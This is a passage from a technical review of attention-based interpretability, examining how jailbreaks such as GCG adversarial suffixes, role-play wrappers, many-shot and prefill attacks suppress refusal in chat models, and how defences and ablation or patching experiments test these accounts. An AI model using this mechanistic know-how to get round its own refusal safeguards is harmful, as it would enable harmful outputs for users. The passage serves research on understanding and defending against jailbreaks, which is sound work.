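The decomposition divides a head's output among positions, but after the first layer the vector at a position also contains information that earlier heads copied there from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive the vector at each position is to each input token, as a share of its total sensitivity to all the tokens. The median share for a position's own token fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

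Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map that could still match 93% of last-layer vectors to the right input token. A vector can apparently retain information about its own word while depending mostly on the context.

In a chat model, information flows only forwards through the text. The vectors at a harmful request can therefore hold information from a wrapper placed before it, but not from a suffix placed after it. The vectors at the suffix can hold information about the request, so the request's content may still reach the reply when attention shifts from the request to the suffix.

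Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace weights back through such indirect paths. They average the heads in each layer $l$ into one matrix of weights, $W_l$, and mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for what the residual stream carries forward at the same position. Then they multiply the matrices for all the layers:

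$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

To compute each entry, rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a final position, then adds up the products. Suppose that the last position never attends to the request directly. In layer 1, a suffix token attends to the request with a weight of 0.5, and in layer 2, the last position attends to that suffix token with a weight of 0.6. Mixing with $I$ halves these weights to 0.25 and 0.3, so rollout assigns the request 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, whereas the last position's raw weights on the request are 0.

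Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each word, they measured how much replacing it with a blank token changed the probability of the right answer. In the final layer, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. For DistilBERT on film reviews, where they used gradients as the standard instead, rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

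Rollout corrects for mixing but still uses only attention weights. If the two tokens in the worked example were inputs to a one-layer model, rollout would still give A four times as much credit as B. Rollout also assumes that the residual stream always carries half of the information, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that it favours early tokens in models that attend only backwards, as chat models do. Some later methods, reviewed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), apply rollout to scores based on Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths instead of the raw weights.

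### Different weights, identical output

Even a single head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose a head copies one number from each of three tokens, and the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in real heads whenever the text is long enough. A head's transformed values lie in a space with at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the length of its value vectors (64 in BERT). If the text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, there are changes $\tilde{a}_j$ to the weights, not all zero, for which

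$$\sum_j \tilde{a}_j\, f(x_j) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0$$

Adding a small enough multiple of these changes to the original weights keeps every weight positive, their sum at 1, and the head's output exactly the same. Infinitely many alternative sets of weights can be made this way, and they can vary in more directions as the text gets longer. Elhage and colleagues give the usual size of a head as 64 or 128 dimensions, and a request inside a role-play frame can easily have more tokens than that.

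Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the proof. The proof treats any set of positive weights that add up to 1 as a possible alternative, but a head can only produce weights from its queries and keys, and the limited size of those vectors rules out many alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to invented weights in classifiers. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are unique more often than the proof implies, though not always.

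For texts where the weights are not unique, Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part that cancels out and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator token, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths. But effective weights can be negative, so they are not shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that avoids this.

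Even given the proof, only some drops in attention to a harmful request would leave a head's output unchanged. Identifying which ones requires the transformed values as well as the attention weights.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In chat models the sink is usually the first token of the text, often a special start marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99.0% of heads in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average before chat training, and 98.9% did afterward. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the start token.

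*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, sets out a common explanation for attention sinks. Under this explanation, the softmax function forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the sink absorbs the surplus. Gu and colleagues support this with small models that they trained without that requirement. No sinks appeared in these models, which had up to a billion parameters.

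The sink's value vectors are very short, so a head that puts most of its attention there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that a weighted sum of vectors can't be longer than the weighted sum of their lengths. Token A in the worked example behaves much like a sink, because it gets most of the weight but has little effect.

Attention sinks complicate any measurement of attention to a harmful request. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the start token, which acts as a sink, 0.10 to the request and 0.10 to the rest of the prompt. If the sink's share rises to 0.84 and the others shrink in proportion, the request's weight falls by a fifth to 0.08, but so does the weight on the rest of the prompt. The head has become less active overall, without shifting attention from the request to the jailbreak's added text.

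Excluding the first token from the calculation would solve only part of this problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes later tokens that behave ordinarily up to layer 22 and then become sinks, with short value vectors like the first token's. High attention on an adversarial suffix could therefore mean that the head is copying from the suffix, or that a suffix token has become a sink.

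A sink with a short value vector can still affect the model's behaviour. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change altered the vectors at other positions much more when they removed the start token. They argue that models learn sinks because sinks slow the mixing of information between positions. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process images as well as text, in which the sink itself encodes global information that influences the output.

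### Feed-forward blocks

Attention weights do not show what the feed-forward blocks (also called MLP layers) do between one set of attention heads and the next. Elhage and colleagues derived their clearest results for models without feed-forward blocks, and they call this omission a major weakness of their work.

Feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, so the effect of a change in attention depends on the model's state. A unit in such a block may stay inactive until its input passes a threshold. If the heads bring in a harmfulness signal just above that threshold, a 10% drop in attention to the request could switch the unit off, whereas with a much stronger signal the unit might stay on even after attention falls by half. The contributions in the worked example are therefore only the head's direct effect on the residual stream, which later blocks can amplify, cancel or reverse.

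The feed-forward blocks also help determine where attention goes. Gu and colleagues point out that the first token can attend only to itself, so no information from other tokens reaches its vector. The key that attracts so much attention therefore comes from the token's own embedding and the processing at that position, including the feed-forward blocks.

### Averages over heads

Several heads in a layer may attend to the same token, and the token's contribution is then a sum over heads $h$:

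$$\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j)$$

Because each head has its own $f^h$, averaging the weights across heads can hide a change in their total contribution. Suppose two heads each have a weight of 0.5 on the request. The request's transformed value has a projection of +2.0 onto the refusal-promoting direction in the first head and −2.0 in the second, so the contributions cancel. If a jailbreak changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, respectively, the average weight is still 0.5, but the total contribution becomes 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8.

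Heads with opposite effects seem to exist. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 mainly copied, so attending to a token made that same token more likely to come next. They also saw hints that some heads delete information by reading it from the residual stream and writing back its negative.

Looking at heads one at a time avoids averaging across them, but a single head may not be the right unit to analyze. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several independent factors determine what comes next. The correct computation, known in advance, keeps the factors separate, but the trained models did not always give each factor its own heads, because the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution.

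### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly tested whether more attention to certain tokens changes what a language model does. They chose function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). Earlier experiments had suggested that these tokens help a model retain context. In GPT-2, for instance, adding commas at likely clause boundaries harmed the prediction of a word 80 tokens later about a quarter as much as adding random words did.

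To raise attention to the function tokens already in a text, they added a constant $\delta$ to the score of each one before the softmax, in every head and every layer:

$$\alpha'_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_j\right), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They first checked that the bias had shifted attention. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The bias barely changed performance in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but lowered it by up to 5 percentage points in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, performance rose by up to 2.8 points at short distances and fell by up to 1.5 points at long ones, for a net effect of about zero.

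Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation rather than driving it. In their view, function tokens matter because of what the vectors at their positions contain. Adding a comma creates a new vector that the model can use, while the attention bias only sends more attention to existing vectors. They connect this with earlier evidence that GPT models store factual associations mainly in feed-forward blocks.

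Dangal and Shakya offer a second line of evidence, but it is weaker than they suggest. Each model had to recall one of four invented names after a stretch of filler text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first among the four in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya regard this as the opposite of what attention weights would lead one to expect. But attention falls off more steeply with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, so the model that retains more attention also recalls better, as one would expect if attention mattered. Both models also recalled names better at longer distances, where they attend less. That result is harder to reconcile with the attention account, although the spacing between the names grew at the same time.

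The bias experiment also has limits. The models have between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters and were not trained for chat, and the LLaMA-3.2-3B result comes from only two runs. The text was Wikipedia prose, which contained no requests for a model to refuse. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The rise was also small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

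The experiment's most important limit for jailbreaks is that it applied the same bias to every head. If more attention to a token helps in some heads and hurts in others, a uniform increase could have no net effect even though individual heads matter a great deal. So the experiment is good evidence against treating average attention as a cause, but it can't rule out that a jailbreak works by changing attention in a few heads.

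### Where the weights remain informative

Despite these gaps, attention weights are exact measures of routing, meaning how much of each position's transformed value a head passes on. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a one-layer model without feed-forward blocks runs twice, the second time with the attention weights frozen at their values from the first run. In the second run, the next-token scores are a linear function of the input tokens, with the attention weights as coefficients. In a deeper model, they are still coefficients within each head. If a weight is so close to zero that even a large transformed value could not offset it, that head took practically nothing from that position.

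Weights can also be informative about meaning if the researcher chooses the right layer. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word in a German-to-English translation model to the German word with the largest weight. Measured against human alignments, the error rate averaged 68.5% across layers but was only 29.8% in the best layer. Using the lengths of the weighted vectors instead lowered these figures to 60.4% and 25.0%, so the choice of layer made much more difference than the choice between weights and lengths. Researchers could also have used the lengths to find the best layer without human alignments, because the layer with the longest weighted vectors was the most accurate.

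Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest. A high weight on the apostrophe therefore means the head is active, and a high weight on the start token means it is doing almost nothing. The weights are easy to interpret here because Barbero and colleagues also measured the value vectors.

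The same could be true of a head involved in refusal. Suppose the request's transformed value in some head has a projection of +2.0 onto the refusal-promoting direction, both with and without the jailbreak text. If the jailbreak lowers that head's weight on the request from 0.5 to 0.1, the request's direct push towards refusal falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the change in attention accounts for all the loss. If the projection changes as well, the weights alone can't show how much of the loss is due to attention.

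## Measurements of attention during jailbreaks

Two groups of researchers have measured attention in chat models during jailbreaks and drawn opposite conclusions. Hu and colleagues attribute successful jailbreaks to a fall in attention to the harmful request, which they call "attention slipping". Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested a similar hypothesis about wrappers and rejected it. The wrappers they tested reduced attention to the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused.

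### A falling attention rate

Hu and colleagues compare each head's attention to the request with and without the jailbreak text. If $R$ is the set of request tokens and $n$ is the last input token, a head's attention rate is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{n,j}^{\text{with}}}{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{n,j}^{\text{without}}}$$

A rate of 1 means the jailbreak text left the head's attention to the request unchanged, and a rate of 0.3 means the text reduced it by 70%. Because the measure is a ratio, a head whose attention to the request falls from 0.01 to 0.003 counts as much as one whose attention falls from 0.50 to 0.15, although the first head's attention to the request was already very low.

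In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues ran the GCG search on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The search ran for 2,000 steps, replacing tokens in a suffix fixed at 60 tokens. They computed the attention rate for every head in every layer at the start and end of the search. The rate dropped on all four models. On Gemma2-9B, the median over heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

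### Dilution by added text

Some of the lost attention is due to dilution. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a prompt with a 20-token request and 10 template tokens, the request gets 20/30, or 0.67. Adding 60 tokens of any kind cuts its share to 20/90, or 0.22, so the attention rate is 0.22/0.67, or 0.33.

That is close to the final rate on Gemma2-9B, but length alone can't have produced the drop from 0.8 to 0.3, because the suffix had 60 tokens at both measurements. The suffix tokens must have come to attract more attention. To see how much more, let $w$ be the attention that one suffix token draws relative to one request or template token. In the example,

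$$r = \frac{30}{30 + 60w}$$

A rate of 0.8 then corresponds to $w = 0.125$ and a rate of 0.3 to $w = 1.17$. On these assumptions, the first suffix received unusually little attention, as one might expect of meaningless filler, and the optimized one received only about as much as the rest of the prompt.

Attention sinks change this calculation a great deal. If the start token draws as much attention as 120 ordinary tokens, it receives 80% of the total attention before the suffix is added, and both 30s in the formula become 150.

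| | $w$ at a rate of 0.8 | $w$ at a rate of 0.3 | Rate with 60 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sink | 0.125 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Sink with 80% of attention | 0.63 | 5.8 | 0.71 |

With an attention sink of that size, each token of the final suffix draws almost six times as much attention as an ordinary token. The same measured drop can therefore mean that the suffix draws attention at the rate of normal text or at an exceptionally high rate. Measuring the attention rate with 60 tokens of harmless prose instead would show which is closer to the truth.

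Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable in a long enough text. If $\delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that enter the softmax, the weight on each of $n$ tokens must satisfy

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

When Gemma 2B read a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap $\delta$ averaged 5.69 over the heads, so $e^{\delta}$ is about 296. A head with that gap can give no single token more than 7.4% of its attention at this length. At 90 tokens, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict the head's attention. The proof therefore matters for jailbreaks that fill the prompt with thousands of tokens, but a head can still focus on the request when the added text is a short suffix.

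Even severe dilution of attention may have little effect on the output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) describes a case in which the value matrix maps the irrelevant tokens to zero. The head's output then shrinks without changing direction, and a later normalization step can restore its length. In a chat model, normalization would only partly compensate, because the head's output is first added to many other contributions in the residual stream.

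### Masked prompts and two existing defences

Besides GCG, Hu and colleagues looked for attention slipping in AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, and in many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. These attacks are hard to follow from failure to success, so the researchers took finished prompts, replaced a random 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the jailbreak text with the placeholder "x", and measured attention at each level. When less of the text was replaced, the attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate was lower.

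It is hard to conclude much from these two trends. Restoring the text brings back its instructions and meaning as well as its effect on attention, and any of these could be what stops the model from refusing. A long run of placeholders also probably draws little attention. If so, the attention rate would fall in the same way when real words were restored to a masked cooking recipe.

The same difficulty affects Hu and colleagues' tests of two existing defences against GCG. Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of the tokens that seem to matter most to the jailbreak. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. When they increased the strength of either defence, attack success fell and the attention rate rose. But both defences damage the prompt, and a damaged suffix may suppress refusal less and attract less attention for separate reasons.

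### Sharpening attention

A more direct test is to change the attention weights themselves, which Hu and colleagues do with a defence they call Attention Sharpening. They divide the scores of all the prompt tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, while keeping the total attention on the prompt constant. If $s_{i,j}$ is the usual scaled score and $A_i$ is that total,

$$\alpha'_{i,j} = A_i \cdot \frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/T)}{\sum_{m \in \text{prompt}} \exp(s_{i,m}/T)}$$

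They tested it on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt. They also measured the quality of replies to 805 ordinary instructions, as the share of comparisons with an older model's replies that GPT-4 judged in the defended model's favour. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

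| Defence | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening cut attack success from 100% to 28% on Gemma2-9B but only to 75% on Mistral-7B. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers selected prompts that had already succeeded. The models choose their words partly at random, so some of those prompts would have failed on a second try even without the defence.

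In the other test, which doesn't have this problem, Hu and colleagues let GCG optimize suffixes against the defended models. The attack's average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at $T = 0.4$ and 23% at $T = 0.2$. Most of the improvement came from models that GCG jailbreaks easily. Success fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama3.1-8B.

The defence works to some extent, but that doesn't confirm the account that inspired it, because sharpening favours whichever tokens already have the highest scores. If a head divides its attention between a suffix token with a score of 2 and a request token with a score of 1, the request token gets 0.27 of the attention at the normal temperature, 0.12 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.007 at $T = 0.2$. If the scores are swapped, the request token's share rises from 0.73 to 0.88 and then 0.99 as the temperature falls.

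Hu and colleagues expect the safety mechanisms to start working again if attention concentrates on the request. If it concentrates on the jailbreak text, they expect the model to lose track of the request and fail to produce an on-topic harmful answer. In the second case, the attack fails because attention to the request falls, although the same change is supposed to make attacks succeed. The account therefore needs a threshold between the loss of attention that lets an attack succeed and the larger loss that makes it fail.

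Two further measurements would help to separate these possibilities: the attention rate with the defence switched on, and the share of failed attacks that end in a refusal rather than an irrelevant reply. The published results for the defence cover attack success, reply quality and compute use. These results could also reflect a general loss of quality, since lower temperatures made ordinary replies worse, and a model that writes worse answers in general will probably write fewer usable harmful ones.

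### Failed attacks and harmless suffixes

If a loss of attention explains why jailbreaks succeed, attention to the request should fall further in successful attempts than in failed ones. Hu and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their results give some reason to doubt the prediction. They found that attention to the request fell on all four models, yet GCG succeeded on only 11% of requests to undefended Llama3.1-8B in the later test, with largely the same settings. They also describe Gemma2-9B, where attention fell from 0.8 to 0.3, as strongly resistant to GCG. Attention therefore probably fell in many prompts that these models still refused.

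*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* includes both missing comparisons, with failed attacks and with harmless text. The researchers tested Gemma2-2B on 30 harmful requests combined with several kinds of suffix. Some suffixes were random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions or demands that the reply open with something harmless, such as a greeting. Others were handwritten demands for cooperation, and 100 came from GCG.

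Instead of raw weights, they measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the attention heads write at the last input token. Let $o$ be the combined output of a layer's heads there, and $c_S$ the part of $o$ that comes from a set of tokens $S$. The "dominance" of $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{c_S \cdot o}{\lVert o \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. This measure includes the transformed values, so attention sinks get low scores.

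In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind, and the request contributed much less than usual. Harmless suffixes did not have the same effect, which supports Hu and colleagues on a point their own experiment left open. But the handwritten jailbreaks did not have it either, so a strong takeover of attention may be specific to optimized suffixes.

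Successful GCG prompts had consistently dominant suffixes, but dominance varied widely among failed ones. Even among attempts that the model refused, suffixes that work on many requests had higher dominance than those that work on few. A suffix can evidently account for much of the attention output without preventing a refusal. Blocking attention from the last tokens to the suffix made successful attacks fail, so for GCG, this attention seems necessary but not sufficient.

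Other measurements of attention add little on this point. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds localized differences between the average attention maps for jailbreak prompts and harmless ones, but it doesn't separate jailbreaks that worked from those that failed. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), which develop new attacks on reasoning models, also report little attention to the harmful request in successful attempts. *Attention-Guided Reward* finds less than in failed ones.

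*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used a stricter control in a study of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to those words raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens did not have this effect. The amounts needed to match because a control that happened to block an attention sink would remove far more attention than one that didn't.

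Kwon then repeated the test on a base model without safety training. The block again reduced harmful continuations, from 64% to 25%, while the control left them at 64%. So the attacker's words seem to work mainly as text for the model to continue, whether or not the model has had safety training.

Prefill attacks also limit how universal attention slipping can be, because they can succeed without any loss of attention within the prompt. The attacker's words come after the whole prompt, so they cannot change how any prompt token attends to the request. Hu and colleagues could still look for slipping by measuring attention from the end of the added words.

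### Wrappers that draw attention without compliance

Gautam and colleagues designed their experiments around a hypothesis they call wrapper leakage. Under this hypothesis, the request's tokens attend too much to the wrapper, which changes what those tokens represent and pushes the model towards compliance.

The experiment combined 200 AdvBench requests with four jailbreak wrappers and two harmless ones, and tested the resulting prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, it included only requests that the model refused without a wrapper, which left 130 for Llama, 32 for Mistral and 198 for Qwen. A language model then labelled each reply as compliance, refusal or incoherent text.

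The jailbreak wrappers consistently shifted attention away from the request tokens and onto the wrapper. But the ratio of attention on the wrapper to attention on the request was about the same whether the model complied or refused. Several other measures gave the same result, including how evenly each head spread its attention, how much went to the start token, and how far the wrapper changed the queries, keys and values. Some of these changes were large, but none reliably predicted whether the model would comply.

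The attention-slipping experiments lacked this comparison, and it counts against a simple version of the account. A few heads may still differ, because an average over a layer could easily hide the difference. The Mistral results also come from very few requests.

In the second experiment, Gautam and colleagues removed the differences between prompts by giving Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B the same request in the same role-play wrapper. They sampled 100 replies from each model, some of which complied while others refused. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a reply complied or refused from the model's activations at the reply's first, third, fifth and tenth tokens.

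The probes predicted compliance or refusal well for Llama and Gemma, especially from the residual stream and the output of the feed-forward blocks. The signal was strongest in late layers in Llama and in early to middle layers in Gemma. The probes did much worse for Mistral, but too many of its replies had the same outcome for a fair test. How heads spread their attention over the wrapper, the request and other tokens did not explain the difference between compliance and refusal.

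A transformer processes an identical prompt the same way every time, so all 100 runs on a model had exactly the same attention weights at the last input token. The runs began to differ only when the model randomly picked different words. A probe at the first token of the reply may have learned little more than which word was picked, and an opening such as "Sorry" largely reveals the outcome. The experiment shows that the outcome can be read from activations once the reply has begun.

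For the same reason, it can't test Hu and colleagues' claim about the last input token. Attention at that token could still have determined the probability of compliance, which was fixed before the first word of the response. Testing this would require comparing prompts with different rates of compliance.

The third experiment tested whether attention heads affect compliance. Gautam and colleagues ranked heads by simple measures, such as how much a wrapper changed the length of their output, and narrowed the list by removing heads one by one on a training set. They then compared removal, which set a head's output to zero, with milder interventions that shifted the scores behind the attention weights or multiplied the head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.

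The mild interventions had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that the removal tests had identified as important. Completely removing the selected heads substantially reduced compliance with new jailbreak prompts, from a baseline of 74%, and left responses to harmless instructions nearly unchanged. Gautam and colleagues still call this removal a coarse edit.

These results are consistent with each other if the selected heads matter mainly for what they add to the residual stream. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it copies from every position, so the effect can't be attributed to its attention weights. The difference between halving an output and removing it also suggests that the response is far from proportional, which thresholds in the later feed-forward blocks could explain. An output of exactly zero may also never have occurred in training, so it could disrupt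 compliance for reasons unrelated to what the head normally does.

The training method in the same paper gives some support to the other side. Gautam and colleagues trained five models so that each head's attention within a wrapped request would match its attention when the request stood alone. Average attack success fell from 35% to 27% on one set of harmful requests and from 23% to 16% on another, but rose from 23% to 25% on a third. On the first set, it fell from 49% to 24% for Gemma-3-27B but rose from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before. Correcting attention may therefore help some models, though the training also adjusted the matrices that determine what heads copy.

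### Why the measurements can disagree

The two studies measure attention from different tokens. Hu and colleagues measure how much the last input token attends to the request, while Gautam and colleagues measure how much the request tokens attend to the wrapper. A GCG suffix comes after the request, so it would not change the second measure. A wrapper placed before the request could affect both.

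The papers also study different attacks. A GCG search can make a harmful reply more probable by finding tokens that dominate the last position, whereas a role-play frame may work by changing the apparent purpose of the request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports moderate dominance for handwritten jailbreaks, which is consistent with this difference. Attention slipping could then be a good description of how optimized suffixes work but a poor one of how role-play works.

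Averaging may hide real effects in either study, because opposite changes can cancel out. According to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), attack text strongly suppresses one group of safety-related heads and strongly activates another.

The position of the measurement matters for role-play too. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form. They took the average difference between the two groups' residual stream vectors and measured how much of it a wrapper preserves. If $r$ is the difference without the wrapper and $\delta$ the difference with it, the preserved share is

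$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

When a wrapper overturned a refusal in the three models compared, the share in late layers was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request tokens, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the share at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. A measurement confined to the request tokens could have missed this difference.

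This partly supports Hu and colleagues' account, in which less information about harm reaches the last position. But most of the weakening occurred even when the model refused, and the measure doesn't show whether attention caused the weakening. For Llama and Qwen, the wrapped prompts also lacked a system message that the plain ones had, but Gemma gave similar results with no system message in either condition.

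Attention statistics may also fail to show whether a jailbreak succeeds because much of the refusal signal comes from other components. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 chat models and their base models. They measured how far each component's output raises the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and how much larger this effect is for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The feed-forward blocks contributed more than the attention heads in all 18 chat models. In six models that can also reason before answering, with reasoning switched off, the median contribution just before the answer was 13.9 for the feed-forward blocks and −1.5 for attention. Information about harmfulness was easier to read from the output of the attention heads.

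A model could therefore collect much the same information through attention in two prompts and still refuse only one, because the feed-forward blocks responded differently. But a change in attention can start a loss of refusal that becomes visible only in later blocks. Weng and colleagues also altered the output of earlier attention heads, which shifted the refusal signal. When they then reset the later feed-forward outputs to their original values, much of the shift disappeared.

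## Ablation, patching and mediation: how they support a causal claim

Weng and colleagues intervened on their models by resetting the later feed-forward outputs to their original values. Researchers have several standard ways to intervene on a model. What a result proves depends on which quantity they change, what they replace it with and which prompts they compare.

### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output during a run with zero (zero ablation), its average output over a dataset (mean ablation) or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation), then checks how the model's behaviour changes. If the model stops refusing a set of prompts when one head is ablated, that head's output was necessary for the refusals.

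The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Suppose a head pushes towards refusal by 5.5 on harmful requests and by 4.5 on harmless ones, so its average over an even mix is 5.0. On a harmful request, zero ablation removes 5.5, mean ablation removes 0.5, and resampling from a harmless request removes 1.0. Only the 1.0 distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The other 4.5 is a constant that later layers have always received, and removing it could disrupt refusal for reasons unrelated to harm.

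Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make a similar point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component will change the answer if it matters for any of these.

Ablation tests only whether a component is necessary given the rest of the model. Kadem and Zheng describe an early study that zeroed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most made little difference to performance. But a small effect doesn't show that a head does nothing. Kadem and Zheng also point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has a small effect and removing both has a large one.

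### Attention knockout

Attention knockout is a narrower intervention that blocks one head, or all heads, from reading one set of tokens when updating another, and leaves the rest of their attention in place. Transformers already add a mask to the attention scores before the softmax (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). The mask is 0 for pairs of positions that may interact and $-\infty$ for pairs that may not, such as a token and any token after it. For a knockout, the researcher sets further entries to $-\infty$, which makes the corresponding attention weights exactly zero.

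When a knockout blocks attention to some tokens, the remaining weights grow because they must still add up to 1. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a sink, 0.3 to the harmful request and 0.1 to other text, blocking the request raises the other two weights to 0.86 and 0.14. The knockout therefore removes what the head copied from the request and increases what it copies from elsewhere. This is why a control like Kwon's, which blocks an equal amount of attention to other tokens, is useful.

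A knockout that eliminates refusal shows that refusal depended on the model reading those positions directly, but not which information at those positions mattered. If the knockout has no effect, the information may have travelled through other tokens, as information about pronouns did in Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. To test whether one head's output explains a jailbreak, a researcher could proceed as follows:

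1. Run the model on the plain request, which it refuses, and save the head's output at the last input token.
2. Run the model on the jailbreak prompt and record the probability of refusal.
3. Run the jailbreak prompt again, this time overwriting the head's output with the saved value.
4. Compare the probability of refusal in the second and third runs, then repeat for other heads.

The patch can also go the other way, from the jailbreak run into the plain one. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching "denoising" when the value comes from the run that shows the behaviour of interest, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore that behaviour. They call it "noising" when the value comes from the other run, which tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

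With jailbreaks, either refusal or the jailbreak's success could be the behaviour of interest, and the labels swap accordingly:

| Patch | As a question about refusal | As a question about the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value into jailbreak run | Is the plain value sufficient to restore refusal? | Is the change in this activation necessary for success? |
| Jailbreak value into plain run | Is the plain value necessary to maintain refusal? | Is the change in this activation sufficient for success? |

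So calling a head "necessary" is ambiguous on its own, and the literature uses the term inconsistently. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score replies, matches noising to necessity, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, but a figure in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reverses the two labels.

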